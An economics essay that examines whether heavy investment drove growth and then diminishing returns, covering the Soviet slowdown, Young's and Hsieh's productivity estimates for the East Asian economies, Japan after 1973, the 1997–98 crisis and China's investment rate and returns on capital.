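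The government could have imported more raw materials or used less energy. In 1980 the Soviet Union used almost twice as much energy per dollar of GDP as the OECD average, and about 30 percent more than Canada, which has a similar climate. By 1988 the OECD and Canada had cut their energy use per dollar, while the Soviet figure had risen. Most Soviet factories, farms and homes did not have energy meters.

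Popov seems to contradict Allen about factories, arguing that planners built too much new capacity and replaced too little worn-out equipment because replacement interrupted production. Soviet industry retired only 2 to 3 percent of its capital a year, compared with 4 to 5 percent in US manufacturing. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define their categories. Allen groups the expansion of existing plants with reconstruction, while Popov groups it with new construction. An old steelworks that added a furnace, kept its old furnaces and hired more workers would support both arguments. In both accounts, planners kept old plants running when they should have closed them and moved the workers to better ones.

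### How waste can look like low substitutability

Economists who estimate a production function usually assume that firms do not waste inputs, which lets them treat recorded combinations of capital, labour and output as evidence of what the technology allows. If planners invest heavily in projects that yield nothing, recorded capital grows quickly while output and employment hardly change. The estimated production function then makes capital appear to be of little use without more workers.

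In the earlier table's example, suppose the true elasticity is 1 but some of the new capital is useless. If 62 percent of the capital added in the first doubling is useful, 18 percent in the second and 4 percent in the third, output per worker rises to 118, 126 and 129, the same as with an elasticity of 0.4 and no waste. Economists cannot distinguish these two cases from data for the whole economy.

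Bairam (1991), in *Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Progress and Returns to Scale*, found that a Cobb–Douglas function suited four of the five branches of Soviet industry studied, all but food processing. Yet Bairam (1990), in *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*, had found an elasticity of substitution below 1 and falling for the economy as a whole. These results are roughly what one would expect if capital could replace labour within most industries but planners sent too much of it to industries with poor returns. That explanation doesn't fit Allen's theory perfectly, because he finds much of the waste within industries such as steel.

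Allen's argument is weaker where he treats an elasticity of 0.4 as abnormally low. He cites estimates of 1 or more for Japan and other market economies, but Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, attribute the large published elasticities to choices of method and to publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour some results over others. If so, the Soviet Union may have differed from market economies more in how well it chose its investments than in how easily capital could replace labour.

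A low elasticity and bad investment also overlap in practice. Ofer mentions Vladimir Kontorovich's argument that new Soviet equipment saved too little labour, so the country kept creating jobs for workers it did not have. One could describe this as poor substitutability, unsuccessful research or bad investment. On the industry evidence, Allen's explanation is the most convincing of the three for the years after 1975, when coal, oil and steel absorbed so much capital for so little output. It explains the slowdown of the 1960s less well, because productivity in all three industries was still rising between 1965 and 1975.

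### How much defence spending mattered

The Soviet Union spent about 12 percent of its GDP on defence in 1966–70 and 16 percent in 1981–85, according to CIA estimates that Allen cites. If the extra 4 percent of GDP had gone into investment and earned the 12 percent return that researchers usually assumed, annual growth would at first have been about half a percentage point higher. An econometric model that Ofer describes projects an even smaller effect, with output growth rising by only 0.12 percentage points if the growth of defence spending is cut from 4.5 percent a year to zero.

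Allen thinks the arms race did more harm by taking scientists and engineers away from civilian industry. The number of new civilian inventions that came into use declined from the 1960s to 1985, while military research expanded. He calculates that if this shift of researchers caused the entire drop in productivity growth, it would account for over half of the slowdown.

That is an upper bound, and the true effect was probably much smaller. Easterly and Fischer found only some evidence that defence spending contributed modestly to the slowdown. According to a passage on the blog Nintil, they also reported that research for civilian production increased substantially between 1959 and 1984. The timing doesn't fit well either, because output growth continued to fall after the government halved the growth of real defence spending to about 2 percent a year and almost froze weapons purchases in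 the mid-1970s.

### Why investment stayed high

In a market economy, companies that earn too little on new factories eventually stop building them or run out of money. Soft budgets protected Soviet companies from this, so low returns did not force them to invest less. According to Popov, planning also increased investment. When a good became scarce, planners built more capacity to produce it. The new factories then competed with existing ones for workers and materials, which created more shortages and more demands for investment.

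The Soviet investment rate did not fall as returns diminished. On Allen's measure it was 35 percent in 1989, higher than when the economy was growing more than twice as fast. Soviet households were giving up at least as large a share of the country's output as before, for much less growth.

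## Capital and productivity in the market economies of East Asia

Hong Kong and Singapore were British colonies and trading ports with mostly Chinese immigrant populations. Their GDP per head was similar in 1960 and grew about 6 percent a year until 1985. But Singapore's investment rate rose from 9 to over 40 percent of GDP, while Hong Kong's fluctuated around 20 percent. Young compared the two cities to find out what Singapore gained from the extra investment.

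One study found that productivity growth contributed 35 percent of Hong Kong's output growth between 1971 and 1990, but minus 8 percent of Singapore's between 1970 and 1990. Growth in capital and labour therefore more than accounted for all of Singapore's output growth. The real return on Singapore's capital fell from about 40 percent in 1970 to between 9 and 13 percent in the late 1980s. Hong Kong's was still above 20 percent in the mid-1980s.

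Young suspected that Singapore had changed industries too quickly. New products are expensive to make until workers have learned to make them well, and Singapore's government used tax breaks and cheap loans to move the economy into newer industries before that happened. In 1980 Singapore made no computer components, and by 1983 it was the world's largest exporter of disk drives. Between 1967 and 1986, workers in Singapore shifted between branches of manufacturing two and a half times as much as workers in Hong Kong. Young also considered whether the official capital stock included machines that companies had already scrapped. When he assumed faster depreciation, his estimate of Singapore's productivity growth rose but remained far below Hong Kong's.

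The contrast in investment is smaller at national prices. Krueger (1995), in *East Asian Experience and Endogenous Growth Theory*, puts Hong Kong's rate at 21 percent in 1973, 31 percent in 1980 and 29 percent in 1990, compared with 39, 46 and 39 percent in Singapore. Hong Kong still grew about as fast as Singapore while investing a smaller share of its output, though it also started with a better-educated workforce, including factory owners and technicians who had fled Shanghai.

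### Four economies compared

*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994) extended the analysis to South Korea and Taiwan. Young used growth accounting with unusually detailed inputs, dividing capital into five types, such as machinery and housing, and workers by sex, age and education. He weighted each group by its share of income, so replacing an unschooled worker with a graduate counted as an increase in labour.

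A rise in the share of people working and a shift out of farming explain much of the growth in GDP per head, before counting any contribution from capital. Singapore's GDP per head grew 6.6 percent a year between 1966 and 1990, but output per worker grew only 4.0 percent a year because the working share of the population rose from 27 to 51 percent. In South Korea and Taiwan, people also moved from farms to better-paid work. Output per worker outside agriculture grew about 5 percent a year in both, almost two percentage points less than GDP per head.

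The table splits each economy's growth into its sources, in percentage points a year, using Young's growth rates and income shares. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan exclude agriculture.

| Economy | Output growth | From capital | From labour | Productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong Kong (1966–91) | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore (1966–90) | 8.5 | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea (1966–90) | 10.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
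| Taiwan (1966–90) | 9.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Outside Singapore, productivity growth was respectable but not exceptional. Young cites comparable estimates of 4.1 percent a year for Japan and 3.0 percent for France in the two decades up to 1973, and 2.0 percent for Brazil between 1950 and 1980. His 1995 version of the study changed Singapore's figure to plus 0.2 percent and South Korea's to 1.7 percent, but his conclusion stayed the same.

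The accuracy of these estimates depends on the official statistics behind them. Singapore did not adjust at least 40 percent of its manufacturing output for price changes. Taiwan assumed in its accounts that civil servants became more productive every year, and removing this assumption lowered estimated productivity growth from 2.4 percent to the 1.9 percent in the table. Young left out inventories because he thought some governments had invented the figures to make their accounts balance. None of these problems seems large enough to make productivity growth in the three ordinary performers exceptional, but an error of one or two percentage points would matter a great deal for Singapore.

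The economists Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau reached an even more pessimistic result by estimating the production function statistically instead of taking the weights from income shares. They could not reject the hypothesis that all four economies had made no technical progress since the war, though this does not show that progress was zero. *Economic Growth in East Asia*, a summary of their figures, attributes 14 percent of South Korea's growth to technical progress, 15 percent of Taiwan's, 23 percent of Singapore's and 35 percent of Hong Kong's. For Japan the share is 46 percent. These estimates are compatible with Kim and Lau's result if the margins of error are wide. They also place Singapore above South Korea and Taiwan, the reverse of Young's ranking, so the finding that Singapore did worst depends on the method.

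### Krugman's comparison with the Soviet Union

Paul Krugman's *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994) brought this research to a wide audience. He called Singapore's growth an "economic twin" of the Soviet Union's under Stalin, because both economies had grown by mobilising people and capital. He argued that productivity would have grown unusually fast if East Asian governments had found a superior way to run an economy, as many writers then thought, and that it had not.

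Krugman illustrated why this kind of growth slows down with a simple calculation that leaves out depreciation:

growth from investment = investment rate × return on capital

If an economy invests 20 percent of its output and earns a return of 40 percent, output grows 8 percent a year. Once capital per worker has doubled, the return might fall to 25 percent, and the same investment rate would add only 5 percent a year.

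Singapore raised its investment rate as its return on capital fell. With Krueger's investment rate for 1963 (17 percent) and Young's return for 1965–66 (37 percent), the formula gives growth of 6.4 percent a year. With an investment rate of 39 percent in 1990 and a return of 13 percent, it gives 5.0 percent, so Singapore was investing more than twice the share of its output for less growth. Subtracting depreciation would widen the gap, because a larger capital stock needs more replacement.

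Krugman's forecast for Singapore hardly depends on the productivity estimates. The share of people in work had almost doubled and could not double again. More than half of workers had no schooling in 1966, and two thirds had finished secondary school by 1990, but education could not rise as much again in the next generation. An investment rate of 40 percent could not rise to 70. He therefore predicted slower growth, though he still expected East Asia to outpace the West for at least a decade.

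The comparison with the Soviet Union describes the two countries' productivity better than it describes their economies as a whole. Soviet output grew 2 percent a year in the early 1980s, while Singapore's grew almost 7 percent a year over the decade. Singapore's capital grew somewhat faster, but the larger difference was in labour. The number of workers grew 3.6 percent a year in Singapore and less than 1 percent in the Soviet Union, so Singapore still had people to operate its new machines. Krugman also acknowledged that Singapore was much richer because it used its resources more efficiently. In his view, it had always been relatively efficient and had only lacked capital and educated workers.

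### Measuring productivity from wages and the cost of capital

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, challenged Young's result by measuring productivity from prices instead of quantities. If workers and owners of capital receive all of an economy's income, then:

output = wage × labour + rental rate × capital

The rental rate is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, which covers interest and depreciation. Output can grow because there are more workers and machines or because each of them earns more. Subtracting the growth in their number leaves:

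productivity growth = labour share × wage growth + capital share × rental growth

Economists measure wages and rental rates relative to the price of output. If an economy pays its workers more without paying its owners of capital less, it must be producing more from the same inputs. To apply the method, an economist collects wages for each type of worker, calculates the rental rate from interest rates, depreciation and the price of capital goods, and weights the growth rates of wages and the rental rate by labor's and capital's shares of income.

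Young's figures for Singapore imply that wages rose and the rental rate of capital fell. Output grew 8.5 percent a year, and labour, adjusted for education, grew 5.7 percent. With labour's share of income steady at 47 percent, pay per unit of labour must have risen 2.8 percent a year. Capital grew 11.5 percent a year, so its rental rate must have fallen 3.0 percent a year, or by about half over the period. Weighting the two changes by income shares gives 0.47 × 2.8 − 0.53 × 3.0, which is the −0.3 percent in the table.

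Hsieh found that the return on capital in Singapore had stayed constant, although the national accounts showed capital accumulating. If we keep wage growth the same and set growth in the rental price of capital to zero, productivity grows 1.3 percent a year instead of shrinking. Hsieh inferred that the accounts might overstate investment.

Fernald and Neiman (2011) compare the two kinds of estimate, in percent a year. The figures cover roughly 1970–90, so Young's estimates differ slightly from those above.

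| Economy | Productivity growth from quantities (Young) | Productivity growth from prices (Hsieh, average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong Kong | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| South Korea | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Taiwan | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The methods agree for Hong Kong and South Korea, so the dispute is about Singapore and, to a lesser extent, Taiwan. Young had replied to an earlier version of Hsieh's work in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs*. He argued that Hsieh's own data gave results close to those from the national accounts once calculation errors were corrected, and that other data also showed falling rental rates.

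Fernald and Neiman offer a better explanation, in which both sets of data can be right. They divide Singapore's companies into a favoured group, which received subsidised loans and tax breaks, and an unfavoured group. Hsieh's interest rates show what capital cost the unfavoured companies. The favoured companies, many of them foreign, paid less and less for capital as subsidies grew, but the market rates did not reflect this.

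Monopoly profits account for another part of the gap. Hsieh's equation leaves them out because it assumes that all income goes to wages and the ordinary cost of capital. When competition reduces these profits, wages can rise while the cost of capital stays level, even if technology does not improve. Fernald and Neiman find that monopoly profits fell relative to capital in Singapore, so the return that Young calculated from all non-labour income fell faster than the cost of capital that Hsieh measured.

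After correcting for both effects, they find that technology in Singapore got slightly worse, much as Young had found. The favoured companies' output grew nearly 10 percent a year with declining productivity, while the unfavoured ones' grew about 6 percent a year with rising productivity. Young had noticed a sign of this in 1992, when he pointed out that American manufacturers in Singapore reported returns of well over 30 percent while he estimated the average return on capital there at under 10 percent. Singapore's planning agency denied giving foreign companies any subsidy beyond tax breaks.

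Adjusting for market power can raise estimates of productivity growth as well as lower them. *Markups, Returns to Scale, and Productivity* adjusts for market power and economies of scale in Singapore's manufacturing, and finds productivity growth twice as high as the usual method gives. The result covers only that sector, and the detailed company data needed to settle the question for the whole economy do not exist. Singapore's productivity growth before 1990 was probably between zero and 1 percent a year, too low to explain much of its success.

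### Whether Singapore invested too much

An economy's productivity can grow slowly while its capital still earns enough to justify the investment. *Does Singapore Invest Too Much?* (Kasa 1997), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, tests for overinvestment by comparing capital income with investment. Over the previous 20 years, Singapore's investment had averaged about 37 percent of GDP and its capital income about 35.5 percent. Investment exceeded capital income in every year of the early 1980s. Kasa could not rule out overinvestment.

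Singapore did not publish detailed figures for capital income, so Kasa inferred them from an estimated production function that treated land separately. Young's figures lead to a different conclusion. He attributes 47 percent of income to labour, which leaves 53 percent for capital and land. Subtracting Kasa's estimate of land rents, about 9 percent, leaves about 44 percent for capital, well above investment. Some of that is monopoly profit rather than a return on investment, so the true margin is smaller. The test therefore can't settle whether Singapore overinvested, but corrected figures for Japan do point to overinvestment.

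The answer may also differ between Singapore's economy as a whole and its residents. Foreigners financed about a quarter of fixed investment in the 1980s and took the profits on it. Residents saved more than the country invested at home, partly because of the compulsory provident fund, and sent the rest abroad. If the government used some of their savings to subsidise foreign companies, residents earned less on those savings than the national average return.

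### Singapore after 1994

Singapore's growth slowed much as Krugman had predicted. GDP grew 8.5 percent a year before 1990, about 6 percent between 1994 and 2007, and about 4 percent between 2011 and 2019. The population grew about 2 percent a year, largely through immigration, so growth per head slowed more than total growth did.

This is only weak evidence for his explanation, because growth usually slows as a country catches up, whether it has relied on capital or on productivity. The investment rate is more informative. It fell from nearly 40 percent before 1998 to between 20 and 30 percent in most years since, yet output kept growing. If the rate averaged 27 percent, with a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5.5 percent, then capital grew 3.5 percent a year and, with Young's capital share, contributed just under 2 percentage points to annual growth. GDP grew almost 5 percent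 a year between 1998 and 2019, which leaves about 3 points for immigration, education and productivity.

A Soviet-style economy would have done worse after such a fall in investment. Singapore's GDP per head is now slightly above that of the United States, although foreigners own much of the production it includes. Productivity still seems to have contributed only moderately to growth. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2010) applied Hsieh's method to 1997–2009 and again found faster productivity growth than the standard method gives. The gains came from higher rental rates on capital, and workers received little of them because wages grew slowly. Krugman was right about the slowdown, but his comparison with Stalin's economy was a poor guide to how well Singapore would do with a much lower investment rate.

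### Japan's investment after 1973

According to Krueger, Japan's investment rate rose from 24 percent of GDP in 1953 to 38 percent in 1973, fell to 32 percent by 1980 and was 33 percent in 1990. Growth fell much more sharply, from 9.4 percent a year in 1963–72 to 4.1 percent in 1973–80.

Unlike Singapore, Japan had caught up through productivity as well as capital, so diminishing returns alone don't explain its slowdown. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, and Japan had also used up much of the advantage of starting behind, because young farm workers had already moved to the cities and companies had adopted much of the technology available abroad. Krugman reports that Japan's GDP per head was 55 percent of the American level in 1973 and 83 percent in 1992.

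Because investment fell less than growth, capital rose relative to output. If capital loses 5.5 percent of its value a year, investing 36 percent of output with growth of 9.4 percent leads to a capital-output ratio of 2.4. Investing 32.5 percent with growth of 4.25 percent, as Japan did in the 1980s, leads to a ratio of 3.3, which means about a quarter less output per unit of capital.

In the late 1980s, cheap credit pushed up share and land prices in Japan, and companies borrowed against their land to build more. Share prices began to fall in 1990 and land prices in 1991. Land in the largest cities kept losing value for more than a decade. Many companies owed more than their assets were worth and used their profits to repay debt instead of buying equipment. Banks kept lending to some companies that could not repay, because writing off the loans would have exposed their losses.

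Japan's investment rate fell from 33 percent in 1990 to between 22 and 23 percent around 2010, and growth averaged about 1 percent a year. The lower rate was close to the 21.5 percent needed to keep capital at 3.3 times output with 1 percent growth and 5.5 percent depreciation (3.3 × 6.5 percent). If Japan had kept investing 33 percent of output, its capital-output ratio would have risen towards 5.

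Krugman expected the recession that began in 1991 to end soon, and did not foresee this. But he was right to doubt that Japan would overtake the United States. If the trends from 1973 to 1992 had continued, Japan's GDP per head would have passed the American level in 2002. At international prices, it is now less than two thirds of the American level.

### The crisis of 1997–98

Investment collapsed within about a year in Thailand, Malaysia, South Korea and Indonesia. The table gives approximate investment rates. Later revisions to the national accounts have moved some of them by two or three percentage points.

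| Economy | Investment, 1996 | Investment, 1998 | Investment, 2006 | Change in GDP, 1998 | Output back above its peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thailand | 42% | 20% | 27% | −8% | 2001 |
| Malaysia | 42% | 27% | 23% | −7% | 2000 |
| South Korea | 39% | 27% | 32% | −5% | 1999 |
| Indonesia | 31% | 17% | 25% | −13% | 2003 |

Thailand's output in 2001 was about the same as in 1996. If it had grown 5 percent a year over that period, well below its earlier pace, it would have been 28 percent larger. Indonesia's investment fell even further, to just over a tenth of GDP in 1999. It later recovered to around 30 percent, so Indonesia is the exception to the pattern of permanently lower investment.

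The crisis began in Thailand, where banks and finance companies had borrowed dollars abroad for a few months at a time to make loans at home that lasted years. The government held the baht at about 25 to the dollar, so borrowing in dollars looked safe, and it was cheaper than borrowing in baht. Much of the money went into offices and apartments in Bangkok, and by 1996 developers could not sell or rent out many of them. Foreign lenders then began to refuse new loans. The central bank spent most of its dollar reserves defending the currency before it gave up the peg in July 1997.

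Devaluation made the debts much harder to repay. A developer who had borrowed $1 million at 25 baht to the dollar owed 25 million baht. By January 1998 a dollar cost more than 50 baht, so the same loan came to over 50 million baht, while tenants still paid rent in baht. Companies that had been profitable went bankrupt, and banks that had lent to them failed. The government permanently closed 56 finance companies.

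Foreign lenders then looked for other countries with the same weakness. In mid-1997 short-term debts to foreign banks were about 2 times dollar reserves in South Korea, 1.7 times in Indonesia and 1.5 times in Thailand. Private capital flows to these three countries, Malaysia and the Philippines went from a combined inflow of about $93 billion in 1996 to an outflow of about $12 billion in 1997.

Investment equals national saving plus net foreign borrowing, which explains why it fell so far. Thailand's current account, which records trade and income from abroad, went from a deficit of about 8 percent of GDP in 1996 to a surplus of about 13 percent in 1998. Foreign financing therefore fell by 21 percentage points of GDP and investment by 22, while national saving hardly changed as a share of GDP. Thailand could afford an investment rate of 42 percent only while foreigners financed part of it.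 When they demanded their money back, the country had to send abroad what it would otherwise have invested.

Short-term foreign debt explains only part of the fall in investment. Malaysia's short-term debts were only about 0.6 times its reserves, yet its investment rate fell by 15 percentage points. Domestic banks had lent heavily for property and share purchases, and those loans went bad when prices fell and investors left the region.

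In South Korea the weak projects were mostly industrial. Large family-controlled conglomerates had borrowed to build competing steelworks, car factories and chip plants, and by the end of 1997 the 30 largest owed about five times their equity. Hanbo Steel collapsed in January 1997, months before the Thai devaluation, after building a steelworks that cost several billion dollars.

South Korean investment as a whole was less clearly wasteful. On Krueger's figures, the country invested about 2.4 percent of GDP for each point of growth in 1963–72 and 3.7 percent in 1981–91, so each unit of investment came with about a third less growth. But a lower yield is normal when a country has more capital, and Young finds that productivity growth accelerated to about 2.5 percent a year in the 1980s. The conglomerates' debts turned low returns in some industries into a national crisis, but South Korea's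 rapid recovery suggests that most of its factories were worth having.

High investment did not by itself cause a crash. Singapore invested almost 40 percent of its GDP in 1997, but it saved more than it invested and had large reserves, and its output fell only about 2 percent in 1998. Taiwan, also a net lender to the rest of the world, continued to grow. The economies that crashed had financed their investment with debts that lenders could recall faster than the projects could earn money.

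This mechanism differs from the diminishing returns in Krugman's article, which predicted a gradual slowdown, not a crisis. But diminishing returns made the crisis more likely, because a borrower whose project earns 5 percent has much less room for error than one whose project earns 20 percent.

### Which economies became rich

Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan now have a GDP per head of more than $30,000 at market exchange rates. Malaysia's is about $12,000, Thailand's about $7,000 and Indonesia's about $5,000. Peak investment rates do not distinguish the richer economies from the poorer ones. Taiwan's rate peaked at about 34 percent, on Krueger's figures, and Hong Kong's at about 30 percent, while Thailand's and Malaysia's both exceeded 40 percent.

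They invested at such rates for less time than Japan or Singapore, and started out poorer than some of the others. But South Korea was poorer than Malaysia in the early 1960s, and its investment rate in 1963 was only 18 percent.

Education is a more consistent difference. By 1990 about three quarters of workers in South Korea and two thirds in Taiwan had attended secondary school, while most workers in Thailand still had only a primary education. In Singapore, the share of workers with a secondary education rose from less than a fifth in 1966 to two thirds by 1990.

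All five rich economies exported many manufactured goods, which forced their companies to meet foreign standards of price and quality. South Korea's exports grew from $33 million in 1960 to $63 billion in 1990. Krueger also points to cautious budgets and government spending on infrastructure. But Malaysia and Thailand exported a great deal too, so exporting was not enough to make a country rich. In both, foreign companies ran most of the advanced factories and did their research elsewhere. In the early 1990s, South Korea spent about 2 percent of GDP on research and development, while Thailand and Malaysia spent less than half a percent. South Korean and Taiwanese companies went on to design their own products. Singapore also relied on foreign companies, but a single city with a capable government could attract enough of their most valuable work to become rich.

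Eight economies are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed, and education and research are also partly results of growing rich. The evidence on investment is clearer. Every economy that became rich invested a good deal, but investment rates above 40 percent were neither necessary nor sufficient for becoming rich.

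## Returns, debt and falling investment in China

China kept its investment rate above 40 percent for about two decades without a crash like Thailand's, yet many economists think it invested too much. This can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that Chinese capital earns too little on average, that the newest projects earn too little, or that households and taxpayers end up paying for projects that fail.

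### What Chinese capital earns on average

Bai, Hsieh and Qian (2006), in *The Return to Capital in China*, calculated the average return from the national accounts:

return = capital share of income ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation rate + relative price change

The last term is the yearly change in the price of capital goods relative to other prices, which is a gain or loss for owners of capital. In 2005 capital received 58.6 percent of national income and the capital stock was worth 1.72 times annual output, so each 100 yuan of capital earned 34 yuan. Of that, 10.5 yuan was offset by depreciation and 2.5 yuan by a 2.5 percent fall in the relative price of capital goods, which left a return of about 21 percent.

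By this method the return fell from roughly 25 percent in the 1980s to about 20 percent in the late 1990s. It then stayed there, although the investment rate rose by another eight percentage points. Bai and colleagues say the return held up because output grew almost as fast as the capital stock and capital's share of income rose. They found no evidence that China invested too much overall.

A company deciding whether to invest would have expected less than the measured return of about 20 percent. Taxes took about ten percentage points. Counting inventories as capital lowered the return by another five, while leaving out housing raised it by five, because the statisticians valued a year's housing services at only 3 percent of what the homes had cost. With all three changes, the return was around 10 percent. The measured return also includes monopoly profits. If companies charge 10 percent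 more than their costs, removing those profits lowers a measured return of 20 percent to about 14.

In a comment on the paper, Olivier Blanchard questioned the capital share, which was 15 to 20 points higher than in other countries at a similar level of development. Self-employment income inflates the capital share in most poor countries, but it could not explain China's high share, because China counted all such income as labour income before 2005. Richard Cooper, another commentator, pointed out that developers and city governments made large profits by turning farmland into building plots. The method counts those profits as a return on capital.

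We extend the calculation to the present by adding up China's investment since 2005. Assuming official growth rates, investment of about 40 to 45 percent of GDP and the same depreciation rate, we estimate that the capital stock reaches about 2.7 times annual output in 2025. The table gives the resulting returns, which exclude changes in relative prices.

| Assumption | 2005 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
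| Capital share of 50% | 18.6% | 8.0% |
| Capital share of 50%, prices 10% above costs | 13.3% | 4.7% |
| Capital share of 35% | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| Official GDP growth, for comparison | 11.4% | 5.0% |

The return falls by more than half whichever assumption we choose. Halving the depreciation rate hardly changes the 8 percent return for 2025, because capital that lasts longer also accumulates into a larger stock.

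If capital's share of income is 50 percent, China's return on capital in 2025 is still above its growth rate, so by the golden rule it does not yet have too much capital. Allowing for modest monopoly profits would lower the return to the growth rate, and a capital share of 35 percent would put it well below. It is therefore much clearer that returns have fallen than whether China has too much capital. Companies also keep far less than the 8 percent return, about 2 percent if taxes take the same share of output as in 2005.

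### What the newest projects earn

An average return can hide many bad investments. Blanchard cited 2003 figures showing that state-controlled industrial companies earned an average after-tax return of 10.2 percent, compared with 15.0 percent for private ones. But the median state company earned only about 1.5 percent, and 35 percent of state companies lost money.

State-backed investment grew sharply when the government responded to the global financial crisis with a stimulus programme for 2009 and 2010 worth 4 trillion yuan, about 11 percent of a year's GDP. Much of the money came from local government financing vehicles, companies that borrow and spend on behalf of local governments without appearing in their budgets. *The Long Shadow of China's Fiscal Expansion* (Bai, Hsieh and Song, 2017) finds that these companies kept growing after the programme ended. They spent roughly 10 percent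 of GDP each year, more than a fifth of all Chinese investment, and put a rising share of it into essentially commercial projects.

Returns declined in the same period. Brandt, Litwack and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Productivity Trends in China*, concluded from national and company data that heavy investment in infrastructure and housing had lowered the return on capital after 2007. Rogoff and Yang (2024), in *Rethinking China's growth*, collected data on property and infrastructure in Chinese cities from 2000 to 2022. They concluded more cautiously that new building may be adding less to growth than it used to in some regions.

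### The incremental capital-output ratio

Critics of Chinese investment often cite the incremental capital-output ratio, which is the investment rate divided by the growth rate. In 2011 China invested 46.6 percent of GDP and grew 9.6 percent, so it invested about 4.9 percent of GDP for each point of growth. In 2025 it invested 38.8 percent of GDP and grew 5.0 percent, so the ratio was about 7.8.

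This looks like a large loss of efficiency, but the ratio rises in any slowdown, even if nobody wastes anything. A country has to replace worn-out capital whether it grows or not, and when growth is slow, that replacement makes up more of its investment. Dividing the earlier formula for keeping capital in step with output by the growth rate gives:

investment rate ÷ growth rate = capital-output ratio × (1 + depreciation rate ÷ growth rate)

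If the capital-output ratio is 3 and depreciation is 5.5 percent, an economy growing 10 percent a year invests 4.7 percent of GDP for each percentage point of growth. This figure rises to 6.3 percent at 5 percent growth and 10.9 percent at 2.1 percent growth. The actual figure for the United States in 2025 was 10.2 percent, higher than China's.

We can also use the formula to estimate how much of the rise in China's incremental ratio the slowdown explains. With depreciation of 5.5 percent, the figures for 2011 correspond to a capital-output ratio of 3.1. Had that ratio stayed the same, slower growth alone would have raised the incremental ratio from 4.9 to 6.5, accounting for more than half of the actual rise. The figures for 2025 correspond to a capital-output ratio of 3.7, so China also needed more capital for each unit of output. This part of the rise could come from waste or from the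 ordinary diminishing returns to accumulating capital.

Holz adds that China's experience is not unusual. The capital-output ratios of Japan and South Korea roughly doubled between the early 1950s and 2011, while China's ended that period only a little higher than it began.

Net investment is a better basis for comparison because it leaves out spending to replace worn-out capital. The United States added 2.3 percent of GDP to its capital stock for each point of growth in 2025. Estimates of net investment by Ross and McKinsey imply 3.2 to 4.6 percent for China. China's new capital therefore seems to yield less growth than America's, but uncertainty about Chinese depreciation makes it hard to tell how much less.

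### Estimates of the excess

Lee and colleagues tried to measure overinvestment directly. They used data from many countries to estimate what an economy in China's position would normally invest, and compared this norm with China's actual investment. Richardson, writing for the market-information company ICIS, quotes their results. Over 30 years, the norm ranged from 33 to 43 percent of GDP and actual investment from 35 to 49 percent. By the end of the period, the excess was nearly 10 percent of GDP, larger and more persistent than in other Asian economies before the 1997 crisis.

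A separate calculation gave excess investment of 12 to 20 percent of GDP for 2007–11, by comparing actual investment with the rate that would be desirable once the economy had settled into steady growth. Such an economy grows more slowly than China did then and needs less investment, so the estimate probably overstates how much China was overinvesting at the time. It is a better measure of how far the investment rate would eventually have to fall.

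Pettis thinks that even these estimates are too low, because several of the comparison countries later went through crises or lost decades, which suggests that they had themselves invested too much. He also argues that after years of investing more than the norm, China should invest less than the norm for some years. That follows if the earlier projects were useful but premature, since a city that built a metro ten years early doesn't need to build one now. But worthless projects, such as an empty airport, don't reduce the need for other investment.

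Pettis also calculated that to bring investment from 50 to 40 percent of GDP in five years, investment would have to grow about 4.5 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP. If GDP grows 7 percent a year, investment can grow 2.3 percent. If GDP grows 3 percent, which was close to what Pettis expected for the following decade, investment has to shrink 1.5 percent a year.

China took much longer, with its investment rate falling from 46.6 percent in 2011 to 38.8 percent in 2025. This required investment to grow only about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP. Official GDP growth averaged around 6 percent in the decade after Pettis wrote, twice what he expected. The investment rate did not rise sharply either, although according to Richardson the IMF worried that it might reach as much as 70 percent of GDP if the government held on to its growth model.

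### Impressive projects that cost too much

Pettis (2026), in *Is China's High-Quality Investment Output Economically Viable?*, argues that an economy that invests too much will naturally have excellent infrastructure. He is replying to some commentators who take China's high-speed rail network, the world's largest, and its modern ports, power grids and advanced factories as proof that it did not overinvest. A project is worth building only if it creates more value than it uses up. If a railway costs 100 billion yuan and all its future services are worth 70 billion today, the country is 30 billion yuan poorer for having built it, even if the trains are the best in the world.

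Pettis cites Brazil, which built large dams, urban expressways and a highway across the Amazon in the 1970s, then fell into a debt crisis in the 1980s that took more than a decade to overcome. He also cites Japan, which had world-class infrastructure and technology when its long stagnation began, and the Soviet Union, which he thinks collapsed economically by the early 1980s under soaring debt. The Soviet example fits less well, because the slowdown there had begun long before and output was still growing.

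Pettis thinks China builds such projects because the government sets targets for GDP growth. It has little control over how much households spend, so it meets the targets by raising investment. After 2008 it expanded infrastructure. When it tried to slow this in the mid-2010s, the economy weakened, so the government encouraged households to borrow for homes instead. After the property market collapsed in 2021–22, it directed credit to manufacturing. Within a few years, many industries had so much capacity that companies were cutting prices to unsustainable levels, a problem the Chinese call "involution".

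Holz argues for high investment because Chinese workers still have far less capital than workers in rich countries. He also disputes that the state wastes most of the money. By his count, state-owned units made only a quarter of investment in the mid-2010s, and four fifths of the financing came from retained profits and other sources outside the budget and the state banks. Productivity growth contributed 5.0 percentage points of China's 9.8 percent annual growth between 1979 and 2013, while capital contributed 4.0.

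The financing figures may understate how much investment local governments control. Local government financing vehicles are legally companies, so some of their borrowing may count as money from outside the budget even though local officials decide how to spend it. Holz also expected urbanisation to support high housing investment for another twenty years, but the property market collapsed after six.

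Holz and Pettis can both be right about much of this, because a country with little capital per worker has many worthwhile projects available, but its government can still choose the wrong ones. Catching up also depends on productivity, and Brandt, Litwack and colleagues find that productivity growth has slowed since 2007.

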